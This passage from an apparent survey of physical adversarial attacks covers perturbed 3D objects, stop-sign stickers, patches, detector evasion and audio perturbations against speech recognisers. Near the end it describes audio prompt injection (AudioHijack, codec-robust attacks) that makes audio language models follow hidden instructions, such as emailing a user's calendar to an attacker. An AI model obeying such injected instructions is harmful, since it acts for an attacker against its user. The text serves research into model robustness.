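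Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are infinitely many transformations. In each round, the program draws some at random, averages their gradients and takes a step. This requires passing the gradient back through *g*, which is easy for rotation and scaling because each pixel of the transformed picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the original.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a camera may view an object from three equally likely angles, and an attacker is choosing among three perturbations that give the target label these probabilities:

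| Perturbation | Front | Left | Right | Mean probability | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.54 |

Optimising for the front view alone would select A over B, because A's loss there is only −log 0.99, or 0.01. Over all three angles, A's loss is (0.01 + 2.30 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.54, and B is clearly better. B also produces the target label at every angle, since no other label can have a probability above 0.39. C has a higher mean probability than B, but its loss is as high as A's because the logarithm heavily penalises its one failure. The method therefore favours perturbations that work reasonably well at every angle over those that work perfectly at most angles but fail at others.

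A perturbation usually has to be larger, and therefore more visible, to work across a wider range of transformations. Some ranges are too wide for any perturbation to work.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. After random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightening and noise, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average.

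The next experiments used three-dimensional objects, where the attacker controls the texture, meaning the colours painted on the surface. Here *g* includes rendering a picture of the object. It can still be differentiated because, for any fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is again a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The program recalculates the weights for every new pose. Across ten virtual objects with 20 target labels each, the classifier reported the target label in an average of 83.4% of random poses, though the rate varied widely between objects and targets.

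For the physical test, the researchers printed a turtle and a baseball on a colour 3D printer. The printer reproduced colours badly, and differently from one print to the next. Sharif and colleagues had handled printing errors by measuring which colours their printer could produce. Athalye's team instead added random colour errors to *G*, along with camera noise and variations in brightness. The random target labels were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The team took 100 photos of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down:

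| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not give an altered print the exact target label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

This shows that a change of angle is not enough to defeat adversarial examples, at least when the attacker knows the classifier completely. It answers the objection about distance less well. The optimisation allowed any rotation but varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas a sign grows many times larger in the picture as a car approaches.

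### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* attacks the road sign itself. The stationary tests covered distances from 1.5 to 12 metres. Its attack, RP2, also averages over viewing conditions, but most of them are real. The researchers photographed a sign from various distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial variation by cropping the photos, changing their brightness and distorting them. They argue that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects. The turtle's makers reply that taking and preparing the photos is laborious and that the approach has no obvious extension to three-dimensional objects.

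An attacker cannot repaint the street behind a sign, and a sign covered in coloured noise would attract attention. RP2 therefore uses a mask *M*, a grid with ones where a sticker will go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask removes every change outside the stickers. The attack minimises

E[ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ(*M* · δ)), *t*) ] + *c* · ‖*M* · δ‖ + NPS(*M* · δ)

with the average over all photos *x*ᵢ. The function *A*ᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign's position in each photo, and NPS is the printability term from the work on glasses.

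The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first running the attack over the whole sign with a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), which leaves most pixels untouched. The remaining changes clustered in the regions where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then placed a mask over those regions, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and ran the optimisation again.

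Eykholt et al. (2018) attacked two road sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network, distinguishes 17 types of US road sign and classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and it reached 95.7%. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone camera from a car that approached from about 75 metres away at up to 32 km/h, then classified every tenth frame.

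| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Stationary photos | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

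Each percentage for stationary photos comes from only 15 pictures, one per camera position, and the steepest angles occur only at the shortest distance. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 1.5 metres away at 45 degrees, for example, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

The attack also works on Inception v3, a larger model than the sign classifiers. Inception v3 classified a microwave oven with a sticker on it as a phone from nine of ten positions, and a coffee mug with a different sticker as a cash machine from ten of fourteen.

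In all the road-sign tests above, a person cropped each picture to show little besides the sign. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting all wrong labels, LISA-CNN mislabeled the sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle's texture was designed for one turtle and the stickers for one kind of sign, but *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that an attacker can place next to almost anything. It extends expectation over transformation by also averaging over scenes and the patch's position in them. In each round, the program pastes the patch into random photos at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusts it to raise the probability of the target label. The patch's colours may differ from what they cover by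 any amount. Since the patch has to work on all the photos, the attacker needs no picture of the scene in advance and could share a finished patch for others to print.

In the demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch also on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers are trained. A photo may show several objects, but it gets only one label in training, so the network learns to respond to whichever object stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. A photograph of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same size, misled the classifiers far less often. The researchers therefore expected a program that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch lies and still find the banana.

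The team optimised the patch in the demonstration on five ImageNet classifiers together, including VGG16. To test transfer, they also optimised patches on four of the classifiers and tried them on the fifth. These patches worked but had to be larger. A printed patch had some effect on a phone app whose model the team did not know, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may explain some of the difference.

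### Classifying a cropped sign and finding it in a scene

A classifier for cropped signs alone is of little use to a car, because the car must first find the sign. A detector does both by drawing boxes around the objects in a full scene and labeling each one.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The researchers argue that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier received the picture. The cropping had also shrunk the sign to 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to overcome.

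Detectors are harder to attack, partly because they make so many predictions. YOLO v2, for example, divides the scene into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. A hiding attack, which aims to make the detector miss the sign, has to keep the stop-sign score low in every box. The boxes also never fit the sign exactly, so the pattern sits in a slightly different place in each. In the earlier experiment by Lu's team, YOLO's detection rate for unaltered signs fell from 30% to 11% when the researchers cut the signs out of their scenes, which suggests that the detector also uses the background.

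Detectors can still be fooled, as part of the same group showed before the end of 2017. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) misled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but only with large perturbations.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. Their attack minimises the highest stop-sign probability that YOLO assigns to any box. They also varied the sign's size and position in the simulated scenes much more than before. YOLO missed a sign covered by an adversarial poster in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With stickers, the rates were 85% and 63.5%. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to make the poster, also missed the poster-covered sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

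These results hold for distances up to about nine metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in two thirds of a second. A detector that recognised the sign from further away would have reported it before the car came within that range.

A test in *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a real approach. The researchers attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one, so the attack has to cause a misclassification in every region. The intermediate step that discards overlapping regions has no usable gradient, so they ran it normally in each round and treated the remaining regions as fixed. They allowed changes only to the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

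The team set up a printed stop sign, altered to be detected as "person", next to a real one in a car park and drove towards both from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Out of 405 frames, it labelled the altered sign a person in 190 and a stop sign in one, and did not detect it in the other 214. A majority vote over the frames would have produced neither "person" nor "stop sign". This counters the voting argument of 2017, at least for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

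Chen and colleagues' attack was much weaker without that knowledge. They ran their 15 indoor photos of each altered sign through seven other detectors. Six recognised the sign with the untargeted pattern in all 15 photos. The "person" sign fooled the detectors more often, but the number of photos in which it was recognised ranged from one to all 15, depending on the detector.

The altered signs were also conspicuous. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that attacks on detectors need changes large enough for the camera to capture, and that such changes are easy to notice on road signs because the signs are so plain.

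### Recent attacks on sign recognition

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects to the sticker attack because, if people can see the change anyway, an attacker might as well put a bag over the sign or knock it down. It adds that self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs, because wind blows them over. The argument is strong against attacks that only hide a sign, but weaker if the attacker wants the sign misread as a particular other sign, or wants the change to stay in place for weeks without anyone removing it. Three attacks from 2025 aim at such cases.

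In December 2025, Ji, Hu and colleagues moved the patch to the rim of the sign (*The Outline of Deception*), because drivers look at the number or the arrow and would easily spot a patch there. A segmentation program traces the sign's outline, and a generator network fills a narrow strip along it with a pattern that matches the sign's colour and texture. The attack succeeded in up to 90% of cases and also worked on printed signs from several distances and angles. However, all four attacked models classify pictures of single signs, so the criticism of the 2017 stickers also applies here.

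*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, September 2025) describes an attack that projects a pattern of near-infrared light onto a sign. People cannot see this light, but many cameras can. The pattern consists of coarse squares because a projection cannot reproduce single pixels, and its optimisation averages over changes in brightness and small misalignments. Earlier infrared attacks could only cause an arbitrary error, whereas this one can also make the classifier mistake the sign for a particular one chosen by the attacker.

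The success rate reached 100% in the best conditions, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. The team attacked systems that find and classify signs in one step, as well as systems with a separate classifier. The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter and the attacker can query the classifier and read its probabilities. Zimmer and colleagues say that many carmakers leave the filter out because it impairs vision in low light. Access to the probabilities seems harder to get, although the researchers suggest that an attacker could get it through a debug interface.

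*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign where there is none. Its posters are meant to look to people like a logo or street art. DiffSign uses an image generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a text description. The attack mainly adjusts the initial noise, rather than the pixels, until the finished picture makes YOLO v5 report a stop sign. A second part of the loss keeps the picture close to a description, such as a painted ghost, from which the researchers removed the features of the sign itself. If people also read the poster as a stop sign, the detector would not be making an error. In the team's user study, 68% of participants took pictures from an earlier method of this kind for ordinary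 traffic signs.

The team filmed 60 by 60 centimetre posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and from several angles. These are the shares of frames in which the detector reported the intended sign:

| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the drop at night to poor visibility. That can't be the whole explanation, because the speed-limit poster worked almost as well at night as by day. The two tests used differently trained versions of YOLO v5, so the detector may matter as much as the light.

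The stop-sign poster also transferred far better than the 2018 patterns. Six other detectors reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames taken from straight ahead on a sunny day. The size of the effect depends on the test, though. DETR, one of the six, was fooled in 99% of frames outdoors but in only 42% of 1,000 simulated scenes with random backgrounds.

Even the 47.8% success rate at night might be enough. The researchers, who also tested the posters on two commercial cars, say that such systems tend to keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack that makes a sign appear may therefore need to succeed in only a few frames, while an attack that hides a sign has to succeed in nearly all of them.

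## Audio that speech recognition transcribes as something else

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser has to produce a whole sentence, whereas an attack on a road-sign classifier only has to raise the probability of one wrong label. Before 2018, researchers could trigger voice assistants with noise-like or ultrasonic commands synthesised from scratch, but nobody had shown that slightly altering an ordinary recording could make a recogniser transcribe it as any sentence the attacker chose.

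Attacking speech recognition is difficult partly because there are too many possible sentences for a network to give each one a probability. The network only rates letters frame by frame, and many letter sequences lead to the same text, so the attacker has no single output to raise. The attacker can't follow the gradient of the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) either, because the rate changes in jumps, one word at a time, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A hand-written formula computes the frequency features from the audio, so the attacker also has to find a waveform that produces the right ones.

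To avoid the jumps in the word error rate, *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) multiplies it by the probability that a random number from a normal distribution exceeds the gap between the model's score for the correct text and its score for the text it currently outputs. That probability changes smoothly with the scores, so the product has a usable gradient. At the smallest perturbation tested, this produced a word error rate 2.3 times that of an attack using the recogniser's own training loss. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell only 53.73% of the altered clips from the originals, where guessing would give 50%.

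Those attacks were untargeted. Making the system transcribe a specific text chosen by the attacker was much harder. When the target text sounded very different from the original, the transcription was wrong but did not resemble the target. It came closer when the two sounded similar. For example, the researchers tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on the image tasks they had also attacked.

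### Adding up the alignments

About half a year later, Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed how to make a speech recognition system transcribe audio as any sentence the attacker chose. The attack targeted Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech. Fifty times a second, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each letter, the space and a blank.

Carlini and Wagner used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss function used to train DeepSpeech. Many letter sequences can give the same text, so CTC adds up the probabilities of all those that give the target text. Merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks (–) turns a sequence into text. For example, "a a b – – b" gives "abb", because the blanks prevent the two b's from being merged.

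Suppose somebody says "no" in a clip of three frames, and the network outputs these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Five sequences, also called alignments, give "no". The probability of each is the product of its three entries: 0.168 for "n n o", 0.280 for "n o o", 0.080 for "n o –", 0.112 for "n – o" and 0.021 for "– n o". These add up to 0.661, so the loss is −log 0.661, or 0.41. If an attacker wants the transcription "on", the probabilities of its five alignments add up to just 0.021, and the loss is 3.86. The attacker can use the gradient of this loss to find how to change the probabilities in every frame to make "on" more likely, without deciding beforehand which frame should contain which letter.

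A five-second clip has 250 frames and an astronomical number of alignments. A standard technique, dynamic programming, computes the sum without listing them.

The features were a smaller obstacle than they had seemed, because backpropagation can treat the steps that compute them as extra layers at the front of the network. Earlier work on noise-like commands had tried to invert the feature formula, whereas Carlini and Wagner passed the gradient back through it. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did the same with a similar formula and wrote out the derivatives. The formula multiplies each frame by fixed weights and applies a Fourier transform, which is a weighted sum with fixed weights. For each frequency, this gives a real part *a* and an imaginary part *b*. The formula then computes the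 energy *a*² + *b*², whose derivatives are 2*a* and 2*b*, and takes its logarithm, whose derivative is one divided by the energy.

### Any sentence from any recording

Carlini and Wagner measured how loud a perturbation is by comparing its highest peak with that of the recording, in decibels:

loudness of δ = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of *x*)

A perturbation whose peak is a tenth of the original recording's has a loudness of −20 dB relative to it, and one whose peak is a hundredth has −40 dB.

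The attack then minimises

‖δ‖² + *c* · CTC-loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*)

while the loudness of δ stays below a limit τ. (Here *c* is the weight of the loss, not of the perturbation's size.) Minimising the peak directly does not work well, because the optimiser tends to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore started with a generous limit. Each time they found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the limit and continued from there, until they found no further solution.

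Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten wrong transcriptions at random as targets for each. An attempt succeeded only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly. All of the attempts succeeded, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB, or about 1/35 of the original's peak. That is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and somebody talking in it. 95% of the perturbations were between −15 dB (about 1/6) and −45 dB (about 1/180). Each additional letter in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder.

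CTC also has a drawback for an attacker. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but minimising the CTC loss also keeps making the "A" more like an "A". This adds noise for no benefit. For a second version of the attack, Carlini and Wagner took the alignment that the first version had found, kept it fixed, and gave each frame its own loss:

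max(highest score of any other letter − score of the target letter, 0)

The loss for a frame is zero once the target letter has the highest score, so the optimiser makes no further changes on that frame's account. Each frame also has its own constant *c*, because some letters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest. This loss function lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, about 1/79 of the original's peak.

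The improvement holds only for greedy decoding, where the recogniser takes the most likely letter in each frame. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but no longer matched the target exactly.

Carlini and Wagner also tried other starting points and targets:

| Task | Perturbation | Peak relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB | 1/35 |
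| The same, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Speech to text at 50 letters a second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Speech to an empty transcription | below −45 dB | under 1/178 |

DeepSpeech can output at most one letter per frame, or fifty letters a second, which is far faster than anyone talks. Attacks on music required a louder perturbation than attacks on speech, and up to 20,000 rounds of optimisation instead of 5,000. The easiest task was making the system transcribe speech as silence. This may explain why longer recordings were easier to alter, since the attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit the target phrase and keep those that do.

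A single step along the gradient, which is often enough to fool an image classifier, did not make the speech recognition network output a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the formula that computes the audio features and to the network's many recurrent steps, which make its response to the waveform strongly nonlinear.

In all these results, the attacker knows every parameter of DeepSpeech and feeds the altered file directly into it. Adding random noise too faint to affect the recognition of normal speech was enough to stop DeepSpeech from transcribing the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation to make versions that withstood such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. None of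 their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

### Hiding the perturbation behind the speech

The peak loudness of the added noise is a poor measure of whether people will hear it. Limiting the peak tends to spread faint noise evenly over the clip, and noise that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be noticeable in a pause between words.

Hearing research provides a better limit on the added sound. A loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses tables of hearing thresholds to discard the parts of a recording that people can't hear. An attacker can use the same tables to decide where to add sound.

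Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit in which a network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a separate search finds the most likely words. They computed how much energy they could add at each moment and frequency before a person would notice. In every round of the optimisation, they scaled the changes by how far the perturbation was below that threshold. They could also let it exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. Before starting, they used an alignment program to place the target words where they best fitted the sounds already in the clip.

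Making the attack quieter made it less reliable, though better timing partly restored its reliability. Kaldi's word error rate was measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack succeeded. The rate was 1.43% without any thresholds, 64.29% with thresholds and an allowance of 20 dB, and 36.43% once the timing was also improved. Across these three versions, the average amount by which the noise exceeded the thresholds fell from 11.62 dB to 7.04 dB and then to 5.49 dB.

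The paper's figure of success "in up to 98%" of cases comes from a different test, which allowed up to 5,000 rounds instead of 500 and an excess of 40 dB. Even with no excess allowed, the system transcribed 91 of 100 music clips as the exact target text.

In a soundproof room, 22 people typed what they heard through headphones. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the altered ones, and none of them made out the hidden sentences, though they may still have heard the added noise. In a separate test of sound quality, 27 listeners generally preferred the original when they could compare it directly with an altered version. They rated altered versions made using hearing thresholds clearly higher than those made without them.

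Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added a term to the loss that sums any amount by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold at each frequency. Minimising this term from the start proved difficult, so they first found a small perturbation that fooled the recogniser. They then removed the limit on its size and worked to bring it below the thresholds, giving the masking term more weight when the attack succeeded and less when it failed.

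The attack was on Lingvo, a recogniser that generates text one piece at a time instead of aligning letters with audio frames. It made Lingvo output the target sentence for all 1,000 clips tested, with each target about as long as the original sentence. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for three listening tests, comparing their clips with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method:

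| Test | Unaltered clips | Carlini and Wagner | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original out of a pair | 50% by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Two thirds of the listeners' answers indicate that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were noticeable. When people heard one clip alone, as a victim would, the difference between clips with masked perturbations and unaltered clips was not statistically significant. People who heard both versions still picked out the original more often than chance.

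### Playing the recording in a room

A room adds echoes, each a delayed, weaker copy of the whole recording. An echo that travels seven metres further than the direct sound arrives about 20 milliseconds later, which shifts it by an entire frame. The recogniser receives the direct sound and all its echoes added together.

The room impulse response, *h*, lists the strength of the sound that arrives after each delay. The microphone then receives

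*y*(*n*) = Σ *h*(*k*) · *x*(*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs over all delays *k*. With a direct path of strength 1 and one echo of strength 0.5 after 320 samples, for example, *y*(*n*) = *x*(*n*) + 0.5 · *x*(*n* − 320). This is again a weighted sum, so the gradient passes through it easily. The attacker rarely knows the exact response, because it depends on the walls, the furniture and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. As with the viewing angles of the printed turtle, the solution is to minimise the average loss over many plausible rooms.

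CommanderSong, which hides commands in songs, had already worked over the air against Kaldi. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, were the first to attack a recurrent network, DeepSpeech, over the air. They averaged the loss over 615 impulse responses from public databases, added random noise, and confined the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. The carriers were four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, and the target phrases were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". A loudspeaker played the clips half a metre from the microphone, and in a second set-up an FM transmitter sent them to a portable radio.

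Yakura and Sakuma report 100% success for all six combinations, but they selected the clips for this. For each combination they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took over 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that worked every time. Nobody in their listening test recognised the target phrases, but the perturbations were loud. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares average power instead of peaks, and higher values mean a quieter perturbation. It ranged from 13.4 dB, where the music has about 22 times the power of the perturbation, down to 0.2 dB, where the two are almost equally strong.

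Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, object that this procedure requires access to the room and ties the result to it. Their own attack on Kaldi uses only simulated rooms, each a box described by ten random numbers: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the time an echo takes to die away. The clips still worked in real rooms they had not simulated, at distances of several metres, and even when the microphone picked up only reflections. Simulated room responses produced more robust clips than measured ones. The attacker still needs full knowledge of the recogniser, and can compute many clips and keep the most robust. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, cite another attack that worked from up to six metres away without a line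 of sight.

Combining robustness with masking is harder than achieving either separately. Qin and colleagues optimised clips over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested 100 clips in 100 new simulated rooms. Neither their masked clips from the earlier test nor Carlini and Wagner's clips ever worked there. Clips optimised for echoes succeeded in 63% to 65% of cases, depending on the permitted loudness, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding masking reduced success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. The researchers say their clips do not yet work fully over the air.

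In March 2026, Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested the combination with real playback. The attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used open-source model, simulates the loudspeaker and microphone, shifts the clip randomly in time, and averages over more than 700 rooms, complete with a sofa and a curtain. A portable speaker played each clip ten times to a laptop. The table also shows what happened when Protopopov left out one part of the simulation (word error rates are measured against the attacker's sentence):

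| Simulation | Success without masking | Success with masking | Word error rate without / with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 40% | 44% / 9% |
| No loudspeaker and microphone | 0% | 20% | 45% / 20% |
| No time shifts | 0% | 10% | 83% / 24% |
| No room echoes | 0% | 0% | 86% / 87% |

Masking helped Protopopov's attack in every case that included room echoes, though this may be due to longer optimisation. Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack, as it did for Qin and colleagues.

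The study has no unmasked control that ran as long as the masked clips. The program raised the weight of the masking term only after the attack had worked in all the simulated rooms, so the masked clips went through many more rounds (11.5 hours compared with one for the complete simulation). Each figure is also based on ten plays of one clip.

The masked clips still sounded noisy. The masking weight had reached only 0.15, when the intended value was 1, and the number of rounds needed grew exponentially with the weight. Protopopov gave up after 10,000 rounds, which took just over two days.

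### Newer recognisers and live speech

Carlini and Wagner had asked whether one perturbation could work on any recording. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that one can if the goal is to make Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, transcribe nothing. The researchers optimised a 0.64-second sound that has the same effect on the model as the marker it uses to end a transcript. With this sound added to the start of a recording, Whisper transcribed nothing in over 97% of cases. The sound also worked on other kinds of recordings and could work on other speech tasks. It is specific to Whisper, though one sound can work on several Whisper models if it is optimised for all of them. The researchers point out that people could use it to keep their speech private.

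An attacker with a recording can optimise over the whole sentence, but an attacker disrupting the transcription of live speech has to act before hearing the rest of it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words from a transcript of the first few seconds. A small network then uses the sound so far and the predicted text to generate three seconds of perturbation with a hundredth of the speech's power. The attack is untargeted, and at best it raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, compared with 15.2% for the same network without text and 12.2% for an earlier live attack.

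The 35.6% applies only if the perturbation starts with no delay, but the system needs 0.6 seconds on average to compute it. The prediction helps much less under realistic timing. Averaged over the four lengths of speech tested, the version with text reached 27.9% with no delay, against 15.6% without text. The averages were 19.2% and 17.1% with a delay of half a second, and 17.0% and 14.2% with a full second.

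It is also unclear whether predicting the coming words explains the gain, because the attack usually did worse when the researchers supplied the recogniser's transcript of those words instead. The perturbations had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, for which the researchers had not optimised them, and nobody has yet tested them over the air.

### When a language model acts on the recording

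Many voice assistants now use audio language models, which take in sound directly and reply to it or carry out tasks. An attacker can target the reply instead of a transcript.

The recording often passes first through a codec, a program that compresses audio for calls, messages or streaming. Codecs discard much of what people cannot hear, including many perturbations. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) therefore change the compressed representation inside a neural codec instead of the waveform. They also average over different compression strengths of Opus, a common codec. Their perturbation lies mostly below 4 kHz, where codecs preserve the most detail.

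After moderate Opus compression, Roh and colleagues' attack still got the attacker's text into the model's reply in 85.5% of cases on average. A waveform attack trained the same way never exceeded 26% when the two were compared directly on one model. Carlini and Wagner had made adversarial examples that resisted MP3 compression in 2018, though for a transcription model. Roh and colleagues overlook these when they write that no earlier attack had proved robust to codecs.

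In that comparison, the new attack's perturbation had about a quarter of the recording's power, so it was clearly audible. Encoding the audio with another codec, AAC, reduced the attack's success rate on the same model to 2% at most. The attacker needs full access to the model, and a perturbation made for one of the three models did not work on the others. The tests were entirely digital, with no loudspeaker or microphone.

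*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack on users who give an assistant somebody else's recording, for example to summarise a meeting or identify a piece of music. The attacker alters the recording, without knowing what the user will ask, so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Depending on the instruction, the assistant might refuse to help, give false information, pass on a malicious link or use a tool such as email without permission.

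Across 13 models, the average success rate was 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, for user requests that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control. The altered recordings also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure, which are closely related to openly available models. The researchers tested these agents only with recordings that had already succeeded on a local model, and they reported the problem to both companies.

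AudioHijack disguises the perturbation as natural reverberation instead of adding noise. Its signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB look very good next to those of earlier attacks, but they compare the altered recording with a reverberant version of the original. They therefore leave out the reverberation itself, which a listener who knew the original might notice.

When the hidden instruction was to look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker, one of Mistral's models often prompted the user for confirmation before sending anything, and the attack's success rate fell to 59%.

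## Which attacks count as adversarial examples

Researchers often use the term "adversarial example" only when three conditions hold: the change to the input is small or goes unnoticed, people still judge the input correctly, and the fault lies in the learned model rather than another part of the system. The first condition matters because a guard or driver won't step in if nobody notices the change. The second matters because the right answer is usually what people would say about the input. The third matters because the remedy depends on where the fault is, and better training won't fix a problem in the microphone, for example.

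Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err. They call it a misunderstanding to also require that the change be imperceptible or that the output differ from human judgment. Either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people, which they were trying to make. They still need a standard of correctness for photographs, and they use the label that people gave the unaltered picture.

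The three kinds of attack meet the conditions in different ways. Adversarial glasses are visible but can pass for ordinary eyewear, and acquaintances would still recognise the wearer. Stickers on a stop sign look like vandalism, and drivers can still read the sign. Changes to speech must go unnoticed, because unexplained noise would draw attention, and listeners should still hear the original words.

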